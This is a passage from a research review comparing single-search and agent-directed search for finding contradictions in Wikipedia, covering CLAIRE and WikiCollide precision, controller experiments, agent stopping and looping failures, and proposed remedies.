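CLAIRE's approximate test counts give 0.857 for r, the share of inconsistent facts it flags, and 0.422 for f, the share of consistent facts it flags. Semnani and colleagues do not apply these rates to a sample in which only 3.3% of facts are inconsistent. In 10,000 such facts, CLAIRE would flag 283 of the 330 inconsistent ones and 4,081 of the 9,670 consistent ones. Only about 6.5% of its flags would be right, compared with 59% in the test.

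AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how rare the inconsistent facts are. Accuracy can be even more misleading, because a program that labelled every fact consistent would be right 96.7% of the time.

On the random sample, people confirmed 23 of CLAIRE's 44 flags, or 52%. With so few flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%, but even the low end is far above the calculated 6.5%. The table compares the calculation with the random sample, scaled up to 10,000 facts.

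| Per 10,000 facts | With the error rates from WikiCollide | As in the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 283 | 329 |
| False alarms | 4,081 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.5% | 52% |

The difference is almost entirely in the false alarms. CLAIRE wrongly flagged at most 21 of 677 facts in the random sample, or about 3%, compared with 42% in WikiCollide. The main reason is probably the filter. A typical fact has nothing elsewhere in Wikipedia that resembles a contradiction, while every consistent fact in WikiCollide had already confused GPT-4o mini. A stricter cutoff for the 700 facts may also have contributed, but Semnani and colleagues do not give the one they used.

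For an editor, 52% is the more realistic figure, at least for a 2024 model and facts taken at random. It would be lower if a low-compute filter first picked out suspicious facts, as was done to build WikiCollide, because the remaining facts would include many of the difficult ones.

The same difficulty arises in other searches for rare contradictions. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for conflicting rules in documents that specify how an AI model should behave. When a language model simply reported the inconsistencies it found, 3 of its 221 candidates (1.4%) were valid. The researchers then required the model to provide three things before reporting an inconsistency: a concrete case in which the rules clash, an argument that nothing could satisfy them all, and an argument that the surrounding text does not resolve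 the conflict. This reduced the candidates to 13, of which 5 (38.5%) were valid.

CLAIRE's verifier already has to consider context and other interpretations, but it can give a high score without proving that the two statements are incompatible. Requiring that proof might have prevented the false alarms over Palladian buildings, but it could also suppress real conflicts that are hard to prove, such as the one over the first Egyptian sentence.

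## Whether agent-directed search finds more than one search

CLAIRE can take ten steps on a claim before the verifier runs. A simpler system searches once with the claim and then gives a verdict. The totals that Semnani and colleagues extrapolated imply about 2.4 billion atomic facts in English Wikipedia, so even one extra model call per fact would add billions of calls. The extra steps are worth taking only if they find contradictions that a single search would miss.

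### The argument for a controller

The argument has three premises:

1. The first query often misses the decisive passage.
2. Reading the results of one search helps the model write a better query for the next.
3. Better evidence leads to better verdicts.

Xie and colleagues base the argument on how people search. People start with one query, read the results and use them to write a better one. A system that writes all its queries in advance cannot do this. Semnani and colleagues had CLAIRE alternate between searching and judging for the same reason. Pavlíček and colleagues cite some experimental support from question answering, a 2023 study by Trivedi and colleagues in which alternating between search and reasoning retrieved more of the evidence for multi-step questions than one search did.

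It is harder to find a contradiction in Wikipedia that clearly needs more than one search. Semnani and colleagues use the claim about the first Egyptian sentence to illustrate reasoning over several passages. An agent could use the article on writing to find the list that dates the seal impression. But the list describes the seal impression as containing the "oldest known complete sentence in Egyptian", which is close to the wording of the claim, so one search might well return both passages.

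Even if all three premises are true, the gain can be small because the effects multiply. For example, if the first query misses the decisive passage for 20% of claims and follow-up queries find it for a quarter of those, the extra searching helps find the passage for 5% of all claims. If the verifier then judges 80% of these correctly, accuracy rises by at most four percentage points, and by less if it would have judged some of them correctly without the passage.

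### CLAIRE against two simpler systems

Semnani and colleagues compared CLAIRE with two systems that search once and retrieve 20 passages. The first, retrieve-and-verify, gives all 20 to one verifier call, which returns a score like CLAIRE's. The second, a passage-by-passage pipeline, has the model judge each passage separately and flags the fact if any passage refutes it. All three systems used GPT-4o, the same index and the same reranker.

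| System | Accuracy (test) | F1 (test) | AUROC (test) | AUROC (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Retrieve-and-verify | 69.0 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Passage by passage | 67.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

CLAIRE's accuracy lead over retrieve-and-verify is about one fact out of 478, and its F1 is the lowest of the three. Its AUROC lead is larger, at 2.1 points, but with this many facts a single AUROC near 75 has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. Because both systems judged the same facts, the standard error of the difference is probably around two points, so the gap is about what chance would produce. Each figure also comes from a single run. CLAIRE's similar lead on the validation half makes a real advantage more plausible, though the researchers used that half to make choices about their systems.

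Reranking helped about as much as the agent did. On the validation half, reranking raised the AUROC of retrieve-and-verify, which searches once, from 76.5 to 78.5. CLAIRE, the agent, reached 78.1 without reranking.

It is also unclear how many passages CLAIRE's verifier usually received, because Semnani and colleagues do not report it. They gave the simpler systems 20 passages to make the total comparable with CLAIRE's, but CLAIRE's budget allows up to 150. The totals are comparable only if CLAIRE tended to search once or twice, or if its searches mostly returned the same passages. If the verifier often received 60 or 100, some of CLAIRE's lead may come from having more passages rather than better queries.

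Changing the number of passages has an effect of up to 3%, which is about the size of CLAIRE's lead. Semnani and colleagues varied this number only for CLAIRE. Giving retrieve-and-verify 50 or 100 passages from its one search would have been a useful control.

The choice of model mattered more than any of this. The table gives AUROC on the validation half.

| Model | Retrieve-and-verify | Passage by passage | CLAIRE |
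|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| o3-mini | 77.0 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9 | 65.6 | 69.5 |

CLAIRE came first only with GPT-4o. With o3-mini it was almost nine points behind both single-search systems, and with Llama it was slightly behind retrieve-and-verify. The prompts may suit GPT-4o best. In any case, a model that judges one set of search results well will not necessarily do better as an agent.

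WikiCollide may be unfair to CLAIRE because a simplified version of retrieve-and-verify selected its facts. That filter would rarely have passed a contradiction that takes a follow-up query to find, so the dataset contains few of the cases where an agent should help most. This may offset the advantage CLAIRE had from supplying the annotators' evidence, but nobody has measured either effect. The 700 random facts would have made a fairer comparison, but the researchers ran only CLAIRE on them.

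### The same claims in small and large collections

A November 2026 study by Pavlíček and colleagues is a more detailed test because it records which evidence reached the verifier. It uses 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a 2019 successor with claims designed to mislead automated systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The same small Qwen model ran every controller and gave every verdict.

The researchers checked each claim against two collections. The small one contained only evidence that human annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten questions with answers for each AVeriTeC claim. Since a search could return 40 passages, almost any query would find the right ones. This collection served as a control because an agent could gain little by searching better.

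The large collection for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 was a full copy of Wikipedia, with 5.4 million pages cut into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own archive of web pages, with 100,000 to 2 million passages. The model and the limits on the evidence packet stayed the same.

The table gives accuracy in the small collection, then in the large one. The tool agent picks its own search methods, and all the other controllers combined keyword and embedding search.

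| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | about 1 |
| Adaptive gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 → not run | 51.6 → not run | 45.0 → not run | 7.9–9.8 in the small collection |
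| Tool agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

In the small collection, no controller beat a single search. The gate and the ledger usually sent the verifier exactly the same request as the single search did. Across the two controllers, 22 verdicts switched between right and wrong. In 21 of those cases the request was identical, so differences in evidence cannot explain those 21 changes.

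The dependency controller, which plans linked questions in advance, lost between 14 and 23 points. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a claim as wrong when a step of the plan broke, even though the verifier still returned a verdict. They left this controller out of the large collection because more text would not fix its malformed output. The result is evidence against using this version with this model, but only weak evidence about planning in general.

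On the large collection, single-pass accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, which left the other controllers room to improve, but none recovered more than a small part of the loss. The tool agent did best, scoring four points higher than the single pass on FEVER and six points higher on AVeriTeC, but it scored 5.4 points lower on FEVER 2.0. The 95% interval for each of these differences includes zero.

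The choice of search method made about as much difference as the controllers did. A single keyword search reached 66.0% on FEVER with one model call per claim, matching the tool agent, which used almost eight. A single embedding search reached 63.4% on FEVER 2.0, better than every controller. These differences are no more certain than the tool agent's.

### How often one search misses the evidence

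The first premise holds up fairly well. The full copy of Wikipedia contained all the evidence needed for each of the 128 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims with annotated evidence. The single pass gave the verifier a complete set of that evidence for 109 claims (85%), while keyword search alone did so for only 86 (67%).

On a later and larger set of Wikipedia claims, a single search found all the annotated evidence for 309 of 488 claims, or 63%. One search therefore missed some of the annotated evidence for between 15% and 37% of claims. It may still have found enough to check some of them, because other passages may contain the same information.

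The AVeriTeC figures look much worse, but they measure something else because, in the large collection, the researchers could check only whether the annotators' cited pages reached the verifier, not whether the right passage did. All the cited pages reached the verifier for 6 of 99 claims. For 60 of the claims, at least one cited page was missing from the archive, so no controller could have found it.

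### What the follow-up searches found

The single pass failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, and the follow-up searches helped with few of them. The gate completed the evidence for one. The ledger completed it for five but lost it for two others. The ledger sent the verifier a different request for about four claims in five, so its queries did lead to new passages, but rarely to the missing ones.

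The tool agent did worse than a single search by this measure. It found complete evidence for 98 of the 128 claims but passed it to the verifier for only 85. On the larger set, it delivered complete evidence for 233 of 488 claims, while the single search did so for 309. An agent that chooses what the verifier reads can therefore leave out evidence that a single search would have delivered.

This is weak support for the second premise, at least with a 9-billion-parameter model. Stronger models may write better queries. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that writes queries for a second model, which searches the web and summarises the results. The agent can search any number of times before giving a verdict. On political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, search raised macro-F1 by 5.4 points for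 GPT-3.5 and by 20.5 for an early version of GPT-4. Both models had the same training cutoff, and GPT-4's queries seemed more concise and brought back more relevant results.

The size of GPT-4's gain is very uncertain because Tian and colleagues tested that version on only 100 statements. GPT-4 may also have made better use of the same search results. Still, the comparison suggests that a small model's queries may not be typical.

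### Differences between identical runs

Many of the differences between controllers are no larger than those between two runs of the same system. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single pass in the large collection, its accuracy went from 62.0% to 66.0% on FEVER, from 57.0% to 51.6% on FEVER 2.0, and from 36.0% to 38.0% on AVeriTeC. The verifier received the same request in both runs for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. The tool agent's gain on FEVER was four points, the same as the single pass gained when it was repeated.

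One possible cause was that the server reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour, because different calls used different batch settings. The researchers repeated the large-collection comparison with one copy of the model loaded throughout. In the first run, the gate and the single pass had sent the same request for 245 claims, but for five of those claims one verdict was right and the other wrong. With one copy, this happened for one claim out of 248.

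With less noise, the gate showed a small advantage. It corrected seven verdicts and spoiled one, which added 1.0 point on FEVER, 4.3 on FEVER 2.0 and 1.0 on AVeriTeC. The interval for FEVER 2.0 excludes zero, but a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The ledger corrected 21 verdicts and spoiled 19. The tool agent corrected 34 and spoiled 24, again gaining on FEVER and AVeriTeC and losing on FEVER 2.0.

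If the gate's gain is real, it suggests that limiting further searches helps. The gate searches again only when the model identifies something missing, and it changed the evidence for only about one claim in six. This avoids most of the damage that the more active controllers did, and it costs a little over twice as much as a single pass.

The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing their system, which could have shifted the results in either direction. They therefore compared the single pass with the tool agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims.

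| | Claims | Single pass | Tool agent | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 216 | 63.4% | 65.3% | +1.9 (−4.0 to +8.1) |
| FEVER 2.0 | 498 | 52.4% | 49.4% | −3.0 (−7.7 to +1.6) |
| All | 714 | 55.7% | 54.2% | −1.5 (−5.2 to +2.1) |

This is the best evidence so far on whether an agent improves verdicts on Wikipedia claims. The agent could be slightly better or slightly worse, but a gain of more than about two points is unlikely with this agent and model. The agent averaged 8.8 model calls per claim.

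The totals also don't show that the agent was right on 23 more claims labelled "not enough information" and on 34 fewer of the others. This would be a problem in a search for contradictions, which is meant to notice when something refutes a claim.

### Whether better evidence improves the verdict

The third premise is true when the improvement is large enough. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), replacing automatic search results with evidence selected by human annotators raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points across four datasets.

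They then tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck is a set of social-media posts about the climate to be checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts. They kept the model and prompt the same and changed only the evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy | ClimateCheck accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One keyword-based search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
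| Selected by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Opus did much worse with poor evidence than with none. It had probably memorized many of the AVeriTeC claims, since fact-checkers had published articles about them, and weak search results may have made it rely less on what it had memorized. An agent has plenty of room to improve on 38.1%, but it has to find good passages, because adding more poor ones could lower that figure.

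Usmanova and colleagues also tested agent-directed search, using an agent modelled on FIRE. Opus searched a second time on 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims. Accuracy rose from 38.1% (24 correct verdicts) to 47.6% (30) on AVeriTeC, but fell from 60.0% (33) to 56.4% (31) on ClimateCheck.

The gain on AVeriTeC is encouraging, but some of it may come from reading more, as with CLAIRE. The second search returned eight passages, while the system that searched once had three. Even so, the agent was almost 40 points below the result with annotators' evidence, so a strong model does not make up for a weak search engine.

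Small improvements in evidence may not improve the verdicts. In the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the verifier received complete evidence for 127 of the 128 Wikipedia claims with the small collection and for 109 with the large one, yet it judged 101 claims correctly in both cases. When the evidence was incomplete, other passages may have been good enough, or the model may have already known the answer. Many of the remaining errors occurred even when the evidence was complete, so search did not cause them.

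Almost all of the drop in accuracy on Wikipedia came from claims labelled "not enough information". The single pass got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collection but only 14 with the full Wikipedia. The small collection often had nothing on a claim's subject, which made it easy to abstain, whereas the full Wikipedia had pages on the subject and the model usually gave a definite verdict. Nobody checked whether the pages justified those verdicts. Either way, another search would not recover the lost accuracy by finding a missing passage, because the annotators had not identified one for these claims.

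FEVER is also poorly suited to measuring the benefit of search. On FEVER 2.0, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 84.7 without search and 84.6 with it, while GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 71.0 with search. They got similar results on FEVER. They attribute this to the claims being simple and the models very likely having seen Wikipedia in training. These tests compare searching with not searching, so they cannot show whether several searches beat one. But if a model does just as well without searching, there is little room for a second search to help.

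On the PolitiFact statements, by contrast, a later version of GPT-4 scored 58.9 without search and 71.7 with it. PolitiFact itself was the most common source, so the agent often had access to a finished fact-check. When the researchers blocked that site in a version using another search engine, the score fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still well above the result without search.

### Why searching for contradictions may be different

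Defenders of agents can reasonably reply that FEVER tests the wrong task. One passage is usually enough to decide a FEVER verdict, and searching further after finding it doesn't improve the score. CLAIRE's task requires that further searching, and tests like FEVER can penalise it. In the Châtellerault case, the test would mark an agent wrong if it found the conflicting date and answered "refutes".

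The FEVER results therefore do not show that one search is enough for CLAIRE's task. The WikiCollide results are more relevant, but CLAIRE's lead there is small, depends on the model, and may partly reflect the number of passages.

Searching further doesn't always require an agent, either. A system could read the top 100 results of one search instead of the top 20, or run a few standard queries for each type of claim, such as a search for the date of birth whenever a claim gives someone's age. That date-of-birth search would handle the claim about Lúcio Costa without a controller. An agent is more likely to be necessary for chains like the Acme example, and nobody knows how many of Wikipedia's contradictions involve such chains.

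WikiCollide includes the conflicting passages for its 331 inconsistent facts. One could test whether an agent is better at locating contradictions by counting how often each system retrieves those passages when all systems retrieve the same total number. This would measure finding a conflict separately from recognising it. The conflicts between articles in WikiContradict would be an even fairer test set because editors found them without CLAIRE.

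The other main objection is that a model with 9 billion parameters may direct the search badly. Pavlíček and colleagues accept this as a limitation and cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which small models searched less often than larger ones and made formatting errors in their search requests. In Xie and colleagues' tests of FIRE, the two small open models also did worse than the commercial models on false claims, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.57 compared with 0.62 to 0.69. However, FIRE uses the same model to search and to judge, so their lower scores may come from either task.

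Among the commercial models, using a stronger one made little difference. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.69 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.67, though o1-preview cost 766 times as much to run. These are 2024 models, and current ones are far better at long tasks with many steps, so they would probably be better controllers. But they would also be better at judging the results of a single search, and the test with Opus 4.8 gave mixed results on whether the gap between the two approaches grows. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind on contradictions within Wikipedia with a 2026 model.

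Training a model to search may help more than using a larger one. CLAIRE's controller follows a prompt and has not been trained to choose useful searches. *EAVer* (2026) instead trains one model to group claims, search, reuse evidence and give verdicts. It is designed for long texts with many claims, where the total amount of searching matters, as it does for a Wikipedia article.

Even a good controller may need fewer than ten steps. In McCleary and Ghawaly's 2026 study of question answering, accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. Combining keyword and embedding search and adding a reranker gave the most consistent gains. Contradictions may take longer to find than answers, but on current evidence it makes sense to improve the first search before adding many more.

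## Stopping too early, repeating searches and leaving pages unread

An agent that can search more than once needs a stopping rule to decide after each step whether to search again. If it is answering an ordinary question, such as when Lúcio Costa was born, it can stop when it finds a passage that gives the answer. An agent looking for contradictions can also stop when it finds one. But if the claim is consistent with the rest of Wikipedia, no single passage can confirm this, so the agent has to guess that the pages it hasn't seen don't contradict the claim.

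### Four ways an investigation can end

Each ending tells a reviewer something different:

- *The agent reports a contradiction.* The reviewer has two statements to compare and can open both articles. There may still be other conflicts elsewhere.
- *The agent declares the search finished.* This is only the model's opinion that it has looked far enough.
- *The agent reaches the step limit.* The budget ran out. The last searches may have been close to something or going nowhere, and only the trace, the record of actions and results, can help to tell which.
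- *The agent repeats an action.* The software detects the repetition and stops the investigation. The model had no new idea, although part of its budget may have been left.

CLAIRE's prompt, as written, allows it to end only with a report or at its step limit. The tool agent tested by Pavlíček and colleagues has no report action, because its task is to collect evidence for a verdict, but it can end in the other three ways. The table shows how often it ended in each way on the same 293 claims, first with the small collections of selected evidence and then with the full ones. The figure of 183 is the total minus the other two counts.

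| Ending | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Declared itself finished | 183 | 119 |
| Repeated an action | 99 | 71 |
| Reached the step limit | 11 | 103 |

All 99 repetitions in the small collections were on the 193 Wikipedia claims, so about half of those investigations ended in repetition. This was fairly harmless, since each Wikipedia collection had only about 50 passages and the agent soon had nothing new to find. The 71 repetitions in the full collections are harder to justify, because there was always more to search.

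The agent's declarations that it has finished are not very reliable either. With the small collections, it declared itself finished on all 100 AVeriTeC claims but still listed an open question for 31 of them. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, similarly found that agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they went on to choose the best product. In the study's hardest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results when the best one was further down. An agent checking Wikipedia could make the same mistake if the first results all support the claim and the conflicting article ranks lower.

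### Too early and too late

Other studies find agents stopping too early. In *AgentGym2*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on tasks that included hard searches with vague or partly wrong descriptions. GPT-5, which they used to sort the failures by cause, attributed 35.2% of those in the search tasks to too little exploration. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. *HALT* (2026) uses a separate model to check whether the evidence covers what a question asks. On three sets of multi-step questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before passing this check on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions.

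Agents also keep searching when it is pointless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-step questions and a search tool that sometimes returned only unrelated paragraphs. The agents whose judgements they recorded called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they generally searched until their eight actions ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them there. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

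Telling an agent its budget does not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues told the small models how many actions they had, the models tended to answer on the last one. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, but the models were no more successful. When an investigation ends at the step limit, its length may therefore depend more on the limit the designer chose than on the difficulty of the claim.

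*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on long searches. It tested six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the relevant documents. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Agents usually found useful evidence early or not at all. Successful runs stopped soon after finding it, while unsuccessful runs continued much longer without finding the remaining evidence.

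Every question in that study has an answer, so a good agent eventually finds something that justifies stopping. Most Wikipedia facts probably have no contradiction to find, so a thorough investigation of a consistent fact will look like one of the study's unsuccessful runs, with many searches that find nothing useful. *HALT*'s kind of check is also limited here, because one can't list every place a contradiction might be in the way one can list the facts needed to answer a question.

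### Repeated searches

*DeLoop* (2026) uses the simplest definition of a repeated search, in which an agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Software can easily detect these repeats, but the definition misses reworded queries. *CARE-PO* (2026) uses a looser test based on Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It counts two calls to the same tool as near-duplicates if the similarity is at least 0.8 for their arguments and at least 0.9 for their results.

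The queries "When was Lúcio Costa born?" and "When was architect Lúcio Costa born?" share five of their six distinct words (0.83), so they pass the first part of the test. "Lúcio Costa date of birth" shares only two of eight words with the first query (0.25) and counts as new, although it means the same thing. Comparing only the results would probably catch the repeat, since both searches should return much the same passages.

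How often agents repeat searches depends on the task and on what counts as a repeat. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) used language models to compare 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries and found that 9% were the same search in slightly different words. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call at least once in 30–45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time. When it planned the whole sequence first, this fell to 1.9% on one set of tasks and 5.9% on another, with similar accuracy in most settings. But a full plan is less suited to cases where the agent must read one article to find the name to search for next. The dependency controller, which also plans ahead, was the least reliable design in Pavlíček and colleagues' tests.

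The best agents in the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues made far fewer redundant queries than the others. But an agent may repeat itself because its search is already going badly, so blocking repeats wouldn't necessarily make a weak agent better.

### Evidence found and then dropped

An agent can find the right passage and still not give it to the verifier. With the full collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' tool agent did this on 13 Wikipedia claims. For nine AVeriTeC claims, the agent reached all the pages the annotators cited, but it kept passages from all of those pages for only four of those claims.

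Under the agent's rules, a passage that appears in the search results can be left out of the packet in two ways. The agent may not read the passage, and it can't include one it hasn't read. It may also read the passage but leave it out of the final selection, because it misjudged the passage or preferred others for the eight places.

In the small AVeriTeC collections, all but one of the 100 claims had at most eight pieces of evidence, so lack of space was not the main problem. A single search delivered all the evidence for 99 claims, while the agent did so for only 78. The agent forwarded an average of about two passages per claim across the small collections. Both methods reached 65.0% accuracy, so many of the missing pieces were probably unnecessary for the verdict.

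Dropping a passage is more serious in a search for contradictions, because the only conflict may be in that passage. Suppose an agent checks Costa's age and reads both the opening of his article and its list of buildings. If it keeps only the list because that mentions the ministry, the verifier has no date of birth and no reason to give a high score. CLAIRE avoids this risk by giving the verifier the retrieved documents without having the controller choose among them, but the verifier may then have many more passages to read.

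### Answers from search results alone

An agent that searches the web usually gets a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets, and has to open a page to read the rest. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied what happens when an agent doesn't open the pages. In one of their examples, a model checked the claim that Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. The model searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

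The researchers collected 225 such facts, all of which had changed after the models' training. They covered sports transfers, company results, deaths, drug labels and other subjects. The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its normal web search. Then they gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same fixed list of ten results for each of 223 facts. Each list included a page with the current information, and the models could open pages or search within them.

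| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.3% (8 of 632) |
| Citations that contradict the answer | 6.4% (62 of 962) | 1.6% (11 of 683) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

The table pools all seven configurations under the fixed results. The models differed in both ability and how often they read pages, so the table does not prove that reading pages prevented the errors. Qwen3 8B, the least accurate model, opened no page in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. The search tool also matters, since Luna opened no page 53.6% of the time with its own search but 9.9% with the fixed list.

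Walters and colleagues got closer to the cause in a second experiment, in which they took 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and put the athlete's current Wikipedia page directly in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the old club. Some totals are below 50 because a model returned an empty reply.

| What the model had | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
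|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma made all 14 of its errors without opening a page, and it made none of them when the page was in its prompt. But putting the page in the prompt also removed the other search results, which could mislead. For about 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet gave the old club. Qwen accepted the old club 16 times with search results, but only once when it had no evidence and could answer that it was unable to verify the claim. Its errors with search results therefore seem to come more from outdated snippets than from memory.

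CLAIRE gets passages from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so it has no separate step for opening a page. It can still miss what surrounds a passage. In the Châtellerault case, a search might return the prose with the date 1515 but not the infobox with 1492 from the same article.

### Trusting memory and retrying a blocked page

Some agents skip checking because the model is already confident. In Xi and colleagues' study, 24.7% of failures in tasks that required finding and combining tools occurred because the model relied on memory instead of verifying it with a tool. Even a correct memory can lead an agent to leave a contradiction unreported. A model that correctly recalls that the Châtellerault title dates from 1515 might dismiss the 1492 in the infobox as an obvious mistake and not report it, although an editor would want to know about it.

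A model that has the right page may still answer from earlier information. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a prompt that stated an athlete's old club, followed by a page with the new one, and measured how strongly each layer of the model favoured each club. When Qwen failed, the new club was typically ahead early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. Because the prompt stated the old club, these failures are not purely an effect of memory. A Wikipedia checker is in a similar position because the claim puts one value in its prompt before any evidence arrives.

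To find avoidable mistakes, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, had an agent attempt 100 questions three times each and compared the attempts on the 32 questions that had both successes and failures. In one failed attempt, Wikipedia blocked the agent's page-reading tool at step 4, and the agent tried it there again at step 13. In another attempt at the same question, the agent eventually switched to a different tool and read the page, and in a third it found the date it needed on a news site. They also found shallow reading, as when an agent repeatedly searched for the date of the 2008 Olympic torch relay in Hong Kong but dismissed the results as general summaries without opening them.

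### Remedies and how well they work

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these failures, but few have tested a remedy on its own. None of the tests below measured contradictions within Wikipedia.

| Failure | Remedy | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at supporting evidence | Require a search for counter-evidence | Only as part of a larger set of instructions |
| Continuing after useless results | Force an answer after five in a row | More correct answers for every model when the search tool failed |
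| Repeating a query | End the search when queries or results are nearly identical | Lower cost in FIRE, with almost the same accuracy |
| Retrying a blocked page | Review the plan and allow a new one | Higher accuracy on general tasks |
| Leaving a page unread | Put the page in the prompt | Far fewer errors for two of three models |
| Missing an error after opening a page | Restate the task after each page | 41 of 157 failed checks corrected |
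| Dropping evidence already found | Keep the first search's passages in the packet | Apparently none |

The forced stop in Zhang and colleagues' experiments works because the software enforces it. Writing the same rule in the prompt had only a partial effect. When the search never works, a correct answer has to come from the model's memory, which does not help an editor who needs the conflicting article. For contradictions, the rule would mainly save searches, and five useless results should not count as a verdict of "consistent".

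Ending a search at the first repetition also saves money, but it leaves the remaining steps unused. Requiring a different kind of query might work better. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing genetic data, sends the model a reminder when it repeats a call, and this ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. But the reminder told the model to write its summary, so the result does not show that reminders lead to better searches.

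Wang and colleagues used a second model call to review each plan against a list of common mistakes. They also let the agent make a new plan when it got stuck. Together, these changes raised GPT-4.1's score on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, from 46.1% to 58.2%. The score was 50.3% with only the new planning step and 51.5% with only the list. Only about 2% of the mistakes found in the review concerned shallow reading, so the gain is weak evidence that the method gets agents to open more pages.

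Walters and colleagues tested whether restating the task helped models check lists of facts in which one line was out of date, a task similar to checking a Wikipedia passage. The software repeated the full prompt after each page the model opened. The share of failures this corrected ranged from 1 of 22 for Gemma without reasoning to 4 of 7 for Gemma with reasoning. They re-ran only failed checks, so the experiment could not detect whether the change made any correct answers wrong. A few failures might also have been corrected by a re-run without the repeated prompt.

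Searching for counter-evidence is the most relevant remedy for CLAIRE's task and one of the least tested. *DoGBench* (2026) cites research in which models tended to look for examples that confirmed their first hypothesis instead of ones that might disprove it. Chen and colleagues' AFP-based instructions include a file that requires a search for counter-evidence and another on when to continue or stop. But the agent chooses which files to load at each step, so it can skip the required search. Chen and colleagues measured gains only for the instructions as a whole.

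Software could enforce the rule more strictly. Before an agent ends an investigation without a report, the software could require at least one query that leaves out the disputed value, such as "When did François de Bourbon-Montpensier receive the title Duke of Châtellerault?" It could also require the agent to check the infoboxes of the articles it has already found. Researchers could test the rule on WikiCollide by running the same agent with and without it and counting how many known conflicting passages the agent retrieves in the same number of steps.

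## Errors in judging the evidence

A verifier that receives the right passages can still reach the wrong verdict. It can mistake a harmless difference for a contradiction, or answer "not enough information" when a passage plainly refutes the claim. On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE raised about 119 false alarms and missed about 28 contradictions. The fact-checker built by Pavlíček and colleagues more often abstained when it should have decided.

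### Differences that are not contradictions

Semnani and colleagues describe five kinds of false alarm that CLAIRE raises, in addition to confusing people who share a name. They do not report how common each kind is. Bayer gives examples from a newer model, GPT-5, by explaining why he rejected 13 of the errors it reported in featured articles.

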